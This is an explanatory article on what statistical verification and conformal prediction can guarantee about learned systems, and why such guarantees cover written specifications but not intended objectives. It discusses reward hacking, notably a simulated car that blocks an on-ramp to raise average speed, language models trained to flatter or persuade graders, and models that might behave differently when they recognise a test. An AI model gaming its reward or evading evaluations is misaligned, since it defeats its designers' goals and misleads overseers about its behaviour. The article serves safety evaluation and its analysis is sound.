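# What statistical verification of learned systems can and cannot say about misaligned objectives

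## Specifications, objectives and what a guarantee is about

Statistical verification checks a system by running it many times. An engineer writes down a requirement, samples runs of the system, counts the runs that break the requirement, and uses the count to compute an upper limit on how often the system will break it in later use. The method suits learned systems, especially neural networks, because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An inspector can therefore learn very little about what such a system will do from reading its code, and a good deal more from watching it run.

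The resulting limit concerns the requirement as written. People who worry about AI safety usually want to know something else: whether a system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers intended. Getting from one to the other takes three separate questions, and they are easy to run together. Does the system meet the written specification, that is, the requirement, reward or labelling rule that somebody actually checks or optimises? Does the written specification express the intended objective, which is what designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down? And what objective does the system itself pursue? (For a neural network, to "pursue" an objective means only that its choices across many situations tend to bring that outcome about. It implies nothing about wishes or awareness.)

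Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew a similar distinction in 2018, in the first post of DeepMind's safety research blog. Their terms, as reported by Analytics India Magazine, were the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"). These closely, but not exactly, match the three questions, since the behaviour observed so far may fit more than one objective.

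### Building it right and building the right thing

Engineers call the first two questions verification and validation. Verification checks whether a product complies with its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what people need it for. According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, a team verifies a product against an approved list of "shall" statements, each of which it must prove by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. The team validates the product under realistic conditions against the concept of operations, which describes how people will use it.

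An example from the handbook shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a safety arming pin must meet a requirement to carry a red flag with "Remove Before Flight" on it in black letters. An inspector can verify this by looking at the pin. But looking at the pin can't establish whether a flag is a good enough way to stop a crew from launching with the pin still in, because that depends on crews and launch pads.

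Statistical verification is verification in NASA's sense, but it replaces "the product complies" with a claim such as "the product complies in at least 99.9% of runs", made at a stated confidence level. This claim is weaker but much more attainable for a neural network. Validation has no comparable formula because it compares the product with an intention, which cannot be randomly sampled.

Specifications are also harder to write for learned systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that formal verification needs a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do, and that such statements are hard to write even for ordinary software. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers specify the task with examples instead. That is why the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) counts the dataset as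 part of the specification and emphasizes whether the data are representative. Its example of a gap is a definition that leaves out people in wheelchairs. A detector could satisfy that definition perfectly and have excellent statistics, and the car that relies on it could still hit somebody in a wheelchair.

The more ambitious proposals have the same dependence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods that aim to provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees. Each method needs a world model, which predicts mathematically how the system's actions will affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification, given the model. Even a perfect verifier does not correct mistakes in the world model or the specification.

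Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), an essay from a company that tests self-driving cars, argues that much of misalignment is a matter of bad specifications. Often, it argues, the training data could not distinguish what people meant from some proxy for it, and verification and validation already has some tools for that sort of problem. It makes no such claim for strategic deception, though clearing away the ordinary failures should make behavioural evidence about the deceptive cases less ambiguous. This seems right, but an engineer can fix a specification error only after something has drawn attention to it, and it is not obvious that test statistics will do so.

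### The car on the on-ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a small, clear example of a wrong specification, set on a simulated motorway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which has them go as fast as possible and slow down when the car in front gets close. A neural network drives the rest. It takes in the position and speed of its own car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and outputs an acceleration. A rule like this for choosing actions is called a policy. The network learns its policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a training program adjusts the network towards actions that earned a higher numerical reward.

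The intended objective was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose even though the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

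In an invented example, 20 cars are on a 1,320-metre stretch of motorway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 average 22 metres per second and take 60 seconds each. If it stops, the other 20 speed up to 25 metres per second and take about 53 seconds each. The average speed over all 21 cars is then 20 × 25 ÷ 21, or 23.8 metres per second, which is higher than 22 even though one car's speed is zero. But if the stopped car waits for an hour, the mean journey time over all 21 cars is about 222 seconds, nearly four times the 60 seconds when it merges.

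Average speed here is a proxy reward. Training uses it in place of the true reward, which expresses the intended objective. Speed was a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually have some range of ordinary behaviour in mind when they write a reward, and among ordinary human drivers higher speeds go with better traffic. The correlation breaks once a policy does things that ordinary drivers don't. In their version of the task, where the true reward is the negative of total commute time, a policy modelled on human driving scored about −2,280 and a policy trained on average speed scored about −57,380. Training directly on the true reward gave −930, so a better policy than the human-like one existed, but training on speed produced a much worse one. The merging task is still a standard test, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating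 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses it with low commute times and gentle acceleration as the true reward.

A misspecification is any difference between the written specification and the intended objective. For rewards, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise test, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it does not preserve the true objective's order of preference. Average speed, for example, is a misspecified proxy for commute time because it ranks blocking above merging, while commute time ranks merging higher.

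Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits an error in the proxy reward, scoring well on it in a way that defeats the intended objective. A flawed reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks, and only five of them reduced the true reward.

Making the definition exact turns out to be awkward. Suppose somebody trains a policy on the true reward multiplied by minus one. The true reward will fall, but hardly anyone would call this hacking, since no sensible designer would have offered that reward as a proxy. Or suppose that training on the proxy gives a policy that is merely mediocre. Is that hacking? Laidlaw and colleagues deal with both cases by bringing in a base policy, a reference policy that stands for accepted behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base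 policy produces, which rules out the reversed reward. And hacking has occurred when the new policy does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here π is the new policy, R is the true reward, and J is the average reward a policy collects over a run, with later rewards counting for less. Blocking the ramp qualifies easily when the base policy is typical human driving, but it might count as an improvement if the base policy produced permanent gridlock.

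Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds. In misweighting, the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, if a city wants short journeys and also gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions, a reward that gives acceleration too little weight will lead to faster journeys with higher emissions. In ontological misspecification, the reward measures the wrong concept, as with the car on the ramp, where the reward uses average speed instead of commute time. A reward can also have the wrong scope, as when a city finds it too costly to monitor every road, monitors only the motorways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Misweighting is easier to find in data than this error of scope, because the records include the underweighted quantity but not the congestion on streets without sensors.

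The same problems arise with language models. Developers train them on scores from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements, or on automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness and flattery among the habits that raise such scores without improving the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them but did not give correct answers more often. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "specification gaming" for failures caused by a flawed specification.

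Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the system learns another goal that matched it during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

### Runs, distributions and detectors

A trajectory is the record of one run, with its observations, actions and outcomes. Traffic varies, so the same policy produces a different trajectory each time, and the probabilities of all the possible trajectories make up a distribution. Nobody can observe this distribution directly, so statisticians use a sample of trajectories to estimate its features, such as the mean speed or the share of runs that end in a collision.

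Distribution shift is a change in those probabilities between the reference data and later use. A change in the environment can cause it, for example when engineers collect their data on quiet afternoons and the policy later runs in traffic from a football match. Further training can also cause it by changing the policy's behavior from merging to blocking, even if exactly the same cars arrive at the same rate. A detector that reports only that the data have changed cannot distinguish between these causes.

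An anomaly is a run, or a whole policy, that departs measurably from reference behaviour. The car on the ramp seems easy to detect as an anomaly because, as Laidlaw and colleagues put it, "human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on on-ramps". But unusual behaviour can be good, as when a car stops on the ramp to let an ambulance past. Bad behaviour can also be normal, as when a car tailgates the way everybody else does.

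Pan and colleagues created an anomaly detection task with known answers. One of them labelled policies as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward. A detector had to recover the labels without seeing that reward, by comparing each policy with a trusted one that people had already checked and found acceptable. It gave each policy a score, with higher scores indicating more suspicion.

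To turn scores into alarms, somebody has to choose a threshold, and that choice determines two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Suppose three bad policies score 9, 7 and 4, and four good ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. A threshold of 5 catches two of the three bad policies and flags one of the four good ones, for rates of 67% and 25%. A threshold of 8 raises no false alarms but catches only one bad policy.

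AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. The seven policies above make 12 pairs of one bad and one good policy. The bad policy scores higher in 11 of them (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the detector tends to score good cases higher than bad ones. The baseline detectors of Pan and colleagues ranged from 45% to 89%, depending on the task and the distance measure.

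A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. For example, suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and one run in a thousand is bad. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad runs and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

All these figures also depend on what the detector measures. When the ramp is blocked, average speed, the measure that the people in charge chose to watch, improves. Collisions probably become rarer too, since nobody is merging. The longest journey time and the time cars spend stopped on the ramp would both rise sharply, but nobody recorded them. Does a wrong objective show up in the statistics, and if so, in which ones?

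## How statistical verification turns test runs into a guarantee

Suppose the written requirement for the car on the on-ramp is that it never collides. An engineer keeps the policy fixed, runs the simulation 299 times with fresh traffic each time, and sees no collision. This result limits how often the car can plausibly collide, but it doesn't show that the car never will.

If the car collides in a fraction p of all runs, each run goes well with probability 1 − p. When the runs are independent these probabilities multiply, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is

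(1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 299, this comes to 0.0495, just under 5%. A higher p would make 299 clean runs even less likely. So either the car collides in fewer than 1% of runs, or the engineer has seen a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call the 1% a 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate.

The 95% applies to the method rather than to this particular car. If many engineers test cars that collide in 1% of runs or more, at most one in twenty of them will get a clean record and issue a false certificate. This does not mean that this car has a 95% chance of being safe enough, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low collision rate was before testing.

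Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the engineer needs about 3/p clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a collision rate of one in a million, the engineer needs about three million clean runs, which take about five weeks at one simulated run per second.

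If some runs fail, the engineer can use the Clopper-Pearson method (1934), which finds the highest failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One collision raises the number of runs needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

All this arithmetic treats the runs as independent, and in practice they often aren't. Test authors tend to write a few templates and then vary them, so that a system which passes one variant will probably pass its neighbours too. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar tests and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the 299 runs carry about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the binomial formula is only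 a rough approximation.)

Even what counts as a run can be unclear. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Claude 2, an older language model from the AI company Anthropic. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. That makes 4 of 328 a failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic didn't publish enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

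### A threshold from 99 scores

Counting failures reduces each run to a pass or a fail. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the early 2000s, instead gives each run a numerical score and uses the scores to set a threshold that a new run's score will probably not exceed. Engineers mostly use split conformal prediction, which splits the data into one set for building the system and another for setting the threshold.

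For the car, the score might be its hardest braking during the run. The engineer fixes the policy and the scoring rule, then collects 99 new runs, known as calibration runs. The 95th smallest score, say 4.1 metres per second squared, becomes the threshold. She can now state that the car has a probability of at least 95%, called the coverage, of braking no harder than the threshold on its next run.

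*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the position in the list as the desired coverage multiplied by n + 1, rounded up. Here that is 0.95 × 100, which is exactly 95.

The proof assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It does not require knowing how hard the car usually brakes. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled pack.

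The new run and the 99 calibration runs are exchangeable, so if no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st (lowest) to 100th (highest). It exceeds the threshold, which is the 95th smallest calibration score, exactly when at least 95 calibration scores lie below it, meaning that it ranks 96th or higher. That is true of 5 of the 100 ranks, so the new run stays within the threshold with 95% probability. Ties can only raise this probability.

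A statistical guarantee can require surprisingly few test runs. With 19 calibration runs, the highest score is a valid 95% threshold, because a new run has only a one-in-twenty chance of being the highest of the 20. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of runs as (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. With fewer runs, the method returns an infinite threshold, which is valid but useless. Counting failures, by contrast, takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

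Conformal prediction needs fewer runs because its guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over the new run and all the sets of calibration runs that the engineer might have drawn. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. But she draws one set and uses the resulting threshold for months. That threshold's coverage, called training-conditional coverage, may be higher or lower than 95%.

The proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows how to calculate exactly how much the threshold's coverage varies. It replaces each score with the fraction of all possible runs that would score lower. If the runs are independent and the scores are continuous, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The threshold's coverage is the 95th smallest of the 99 fractions, so it follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution,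 with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.02.

So if a hundred teams each calibrated a threshold this way, about 44 would have real coverage below 95%, and two or three would have less than 90%. No team could tell from its own 99 scores whether it was one of these. A team that wants more assurance can use the 98th smallest score instead, which gives coverage of at least 95% for about 96% of calibration sets. Or it can collect more runs. With 999 runs, the standard deviation of coverage falls to 0.007.

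Whether the weaker promise is good enough depends on who is relying on it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, designed a system to warn drivers of danger and asked whether 30 recorded dangerous situations could guarantee that it would miss fewer than 5%. Counting can't do it, since even a fixed system that caught all 30 would have an upper bound of 9.5%. Conformal prediction can, by setting the warning threshold from the 30 scores. A driver who meets one such emergency in a lifetime has little reason to want more than that. But a company with thousands of cars may have less confidence in it, Luo and colleagues say, because the failures could be correlated, and the guarantee does not rule out many cars missing their warnings together. (They found little correlation in two real driving datasets.)

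The two procedures are easy to confuse. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) identify several papers in robotics and control that used conformal prediction to certify a failure rate, and argue that the certificates are invalid. Conformal prediction guarantees how often a predicted set of scores will contain the next score. When the only scores are pass and fail, the method can meet that guarantee by sometimes predicting "pass or fail", which always contains the next score.

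The engineer could make a similar mistake with the car. Suppose the requirement sets a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared. The 95th smallest of 99 scores is 4.1, and she cites the theorem to claim that the car breaks the limit in at most 5% of runs. But a car that breaks the limit in 6% of runs would still have its 95th score under the limit in about 28% of such 99-run tests. The theorem applies to a threshold computed from the scores, and she has used it for a fixed limit. For a fixed limit, she should count the violations. Four violations in 99 runs give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 9% on the violation rate.

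### What the proofs assume and what they leave free

Both procedures require the system to stay fixed, but people test systems in order to improve them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the old test record is, if anything, worth less after retraining than after a repair.

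The scoring rule also has to be fixed before calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model tends to fit the data it learned from unusually well, so those data will have lower scores than a new case, and a threshold based on them will be too low. Setting aside separate runs for calibration avoids this. An engineer who tries twenty scoring rules on the same 99 runs and keeps the one with the most favorable threshold creates the same problem.

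The third assumption is that the calibration and future runs are exchangeable or, for the counting method, that they are independent and have the same failure probability.

Beyond this, the proofs require very little. They don't require the neural network to be accurate, the scores to follow a bell curve, or anyone to understand why the car brakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage holds for any score function, whatever it measures, though a bad choice makes the result uninformative. Lindemann and colleagues, for example, score how far a run stays from breaking a formula in temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order and timing of events. An engineer who instead assigned each run a random number and took the 95th smallest of 99 would still have a threshold with 95% coverage.

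Average speed can also be used as the score. If the engineer calibrates on 99 runs in which the car blocks the on-ramp, she gets a speed that traffic will reach in at least 95% of future runs. This guarantee is as valid for a car that blocks the ramp, so that its passengers never reach their destination, as it would be for a car that merges.

### When future runs differ from the test runs

Engineers have less control over exchangeability than over the other two assumptions, since nobody can make next winter's traffic resemble last summer's. But the damage from breaking it is limited. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

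*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof that coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the distributions in testing and in use. For any given threshold, a run scoring at or below it is an event, and the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most this distance. The same bound holds after averaging over the thresholds that calibration might produce. If the distance is 0.1, a threshold with 95% coverage in testing has at least 85% coverage in use.

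Suppose the engineer tested the car only on quiet afternoons, and one run in ten now takes place in traffic from a football match. If the car exceeds its threshold every time in match traffic, coverage falls to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, close to the worst case. If it handles match traffic as well as quiet traffic, coverage doesn't fall. The distance alone doesn't determine which of these will happen.

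The bound also applies to failure rates, where the same shift matters much more because the rates are small. A shift of 0.1 turns an upper bound of 1% into 11%. A shift of only 0.001 turns one in a million into about one in a thousand, so three million clean runs might support a claim that three thousand would have supported nearly as well. To guarantee that failures are very rare, the shift between test and real conditions has to be about as small as the failure rate being claimed.

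Only changes that affect the scores can weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound for data that need not be exchangeable, and this bound depends on the distribution of the scores, not of everything that happened in the runs. If the cars on the motorway change colour, the runs are different but the braking scores are not, so the coverage guarantee still holds. Similarly, a policy could change its behaviour a great deal without weakening the guarantee, as long as the change did not affect the score. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance.

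Barber and colleagues found that shifts in Australian electricity data pushed the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction far below its 90% target for a substantial period. They kept coverage near the target by giving recent data more weight, which works if the recent past resembles the near future. Lindemann and colleagues instead assume a limit on the size of the shift and raise the threshold accordingly. If that limit is large enough, the threshold again becomes infinite. The user also has to supply the limit, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the probability densities. They derive other bounds on the average loss of coverage, one of which needs only unlabelled data from the new setting.

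*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) directly tests what happens when exchangeability is broken. It studies detectors that may decline to answer when unsure, such as one that tells AI-generated images from photographs. A certified rule uses calibration data to choose how sure the detector must be before it answers. The rule guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among the answers will stay within a budget, so it may exceed the budget in up to 10% of trials.

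In the cleanest experiment, Zhou and Wang created artificial data in six groups, some harder than others. When they mixed all the groups and split the data at random, the two best certified rules went over budget in at most 1% of trials. When they used the same data and mathematics but calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, those rules went over budget in 9–30% of trials.

They had built these groups to differ sharply, and the results on real data were more mixed. For machines monitored by sound, calibrating on some machine types and testing on others raised the rate for one of the certified rules from 0–2% to 18–26% with three of the four scoring methods. For images from unfamiliar generators, the rate rose to at most 6%, which is within the allowance.

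The failures depended on which generators made the images. With one threshold for all images, fakes made up 0–2% of the images the detector accepted for two of the seven generators, and 23–30% for two others. In 100 trials with different generators held out, the certified rule never went over budget when the test set contained at most one of the three generators that Zhou and Wang class as hardest, and always did when it contained all three. The certificate was an average over the groups in the calibration data, so it did not protect someone who encountered only the hard ones. At one budget, setting a separate threshold for each group and using the strictest cut violations on the artificial data from 27% to 1%, but it also cut how often the detector answered from 62% to 2%.

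For language models, the gap between test and use may be wide. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. Such a difference is to be expected when test prompts imitate attackers, and Kaur notes that they might still resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection exists. But a clean test record puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use without some assumption that links the test distribution to the distribution in use.

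### Rare failures

Even with perfect exchangeability, there are failure rates too low for testing to establish. Kaur measures this by asking how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or, after a safety improvement, 0.05%. Testers try 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and the model never gives a harmful response. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this was in the two cases:

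(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence either way. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, down from 50%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops to 7%. On average, a test of this size would produce about five harmful responses at a rate of 1% but only about half of one at 0.1%, so seeing none is stronger evidence against the 1% rate.

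| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Likelihood ratio of a clean result, against half the rate | Clean prompts needed for a 95% bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 299,572 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief on a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the safer model once the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Changing how the results are scored or summarised doesn't help, because processing cannot add information that the trials did not contain. These calculations use assumed harm rates. Nobody has good measurements of the real rates for the most dangerous kinds of request, so we don't know which fall below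 that threshold.

Dismissing benchmarks altogether is the opposite error, and the same formulas show why. If the worse model's harm rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful response would be. Even a single harmful response would favour the safer model, because the worse one should have produced about five. When the rate is below about 0.13%, a single harmful response is the stronger evidence.

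Testers can get the same evidence from fewer tests by using skilled attackers instead of adding prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack by this team provides as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The evidence comes from the difference between the two success rates, so a team that was equally likely to break either model would provide none. To estimate the 90% figure, testers must first try the team on a model they know to be unsafe, and the estimate will be too high for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

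Software engineers reached similar limits a generation ago. The standard requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

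t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from those beliefs. For example, someone who wants a median life of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

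Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion from the binomial formula in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

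Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the faults in one experimental program and estimated that the last fault they needed to remove would alone take 340,000 years to appear.

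Computers have since become much faster, and it is easy to run many copies of a neural network in simulation. Running a million copies would reduce Butler and Finelli's wait to about 14 months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument. In it, they accepted that easier simulation had moved the limits of what testing can show. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. But as the number of runs grows, they wrote, other doubts come to matter more than the statistics, including whether the simulator can be trusted and whether the test oracle, which decides if each run has passed, is correct.

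## Why a guarantee for the written specification does not cover the intended objective

Even if the simulator is accurate and the collision counter never makes a mistake, the engineer's 299 clean runs support a guarantee only for the requirement she wrote, that the car doesn't collide. A car that stops on the ramp and stays there would pass every run without getting its passengers to their destination.

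The runs that fail the intended objective are of two sorts. Some also fail the written specification, and the others pass it. No run belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add:

P(fails intended) = P(fails written and fails intended) + P(passes written and fails intended)

The first term on the right can't exceed P(fails written), because every run it counts fails the written specification. Therefore

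P(fails intended) ≤ P(fails written) + P(passes written and fails intended)

The last term is the specification gap. Testing against the written specification limits the first term only. The gap is also a lower limit on P(fails intended), since every run in it is a failure by the intended objective. If a car never collides, its true failure rate is exactly the gap, which for the car on the ramp is close to 100%. (The inequality can also be too pessimistic. A car that knocks over a plastic cone might fail the collision rule and still give its passengers a perfectly good journey.)

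The same 299 runs cannot put a useful upper limit on the gap. Suppose two cities test the same car in the same simulator and record only whether it collides. People in the first city want only to avoid collisions, so the gap is zero. People in the second also want to get to work, and the gap there is nearly 100%. The records are identical, so any formula applied to them gives the same limit for both cities, and that limit must be close to 100% to be valid in the second.

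Conformal prediction has the same limit. Its guarantee holds for any score, including average speed, and it holds even when the labels are wrong. If the engineer's labeller marks every blocked ramp as a success, the same wrong rule applies to the calibration runs and to the new run. The scores are still exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but for the quantity defined by the wrong labels.

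Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show what is needed to extend a guarantee from a stand-in to the quantity of interest. They study agents that plan with a learned world model, and they want to limit the error in the model's prediction of how much better one plan is than another. When that error can't be measured, they calibrate on a stand-in. If the conformal limit falls below the stand-in with probability at most α, and the true error exceeds the stand-in with probability at most β, then the limit falls below the true error with probability at most α + β. Calibration establishes the bound α, but β needs separate evidence. Without what they call "a proven bridge", a guarantee for another target, such as pixel error, does not limit the error that matters.

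### Random and systematic label errors

Conformal prediction can still reach its target coverage of the correct labels when some of the calibration labels are wrong. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 small photographs that about 50 people had each labelled. They calibrated on one person's labels, about 5% of which disagreed with the majority. The method was supposed to produce sets of candidate labels that contained the majority's choice 90% of the time, and they contained it about 93% of the time. A haphazard mistake usually looks implausible to the classifier and so gets a high score. A few such scores raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger than they need to be.

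Random errors are often harmless in failure counts too. Suppose 2% of runs truly fail, and a labeller mislabels a random 5% of runs. She will record failures in about 6.8% of runs, because she mislabels far more good runs than failed ones. An upper bound on the rate she records is therefore also a valid upper bound on the true rate, though a loose one.

Suppose another labeller's only mistake is to pass every blocked ramp, and blocked ramps make up half of the failures. He is right about 99% of runs, compared with her 95%, but he records a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. More runs make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong rate, until his upper limit settles just above 1%.

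Einbinder and colleagues found the same division in their own experiments. In artificial data with ten classes, they changed 5% of the labels. When they picked the new labels at random, coverage rose to about 94% for a classifier that knew the true probabilities. When they relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one, coverage fell below the 90% target. They point out that this second pattern is not unusual in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. Failures of a well-tested system are also rare, and it seems likely that tired or hurried reviewers will make the same mistake with them. In predictions of a continuous quantity, errors that all pushed the labels upwards, or that pulled them towards the average, also lowered coverage. (The upward errors stopped doing this when the researchers trained the model on clean data and used the bad labels only for calibration.)

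In general, label errors can move coverage in either direction. Einbinder and colleagues prove that whenever the labels differ from the truth, some score function makes coverage worse. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on coverage without assuming anything about how the errors arise.

Corrections exist for errors whose pattern is known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) gives a method for recovering the right threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known. The method assumes that among images with the same true label, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the image. A misspecification breaks this assumption. Among bad journeys, the collision rule goes wrong on the ones where the car blocks the ramp, rather than on a random selection, and a policy trained on this flawed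 rule may produce more and more of them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the human judgements that companies use to train language models as noisy, subjective, different from one annotator to the next, and potentially biased. Hiring more annotators and averaging their judgements reduces the noise but not a bias that they all share.

### Auditing the runs that passed

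To limit the gap, someone has to look at runs that passed and judge them by the intended objective. Suppose the car now merges properly most of the time. The engineer picks 200 collision-free runs at random and shows the recordings to people who know what passengers want. She doesn't give them the collision rule, since judges who follow the written specification would repeat its mistakes. They judge 6 of the 200 runs unacceptable.

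That is 3%, but the sample might have been a lucky one. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 6.4% on the share of passing runs that fail the intended objective. The gap equals this share multiplied by the probability of passing, so it is at most 6.4% too. At the same confidence level, 299 runs without a collision limit the collision rate to 1.2%. Adding the two gives

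P(fails intended) ≤ 1.2% + 6.4% = 7.6%

Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the total holds with at least 95% confidence.

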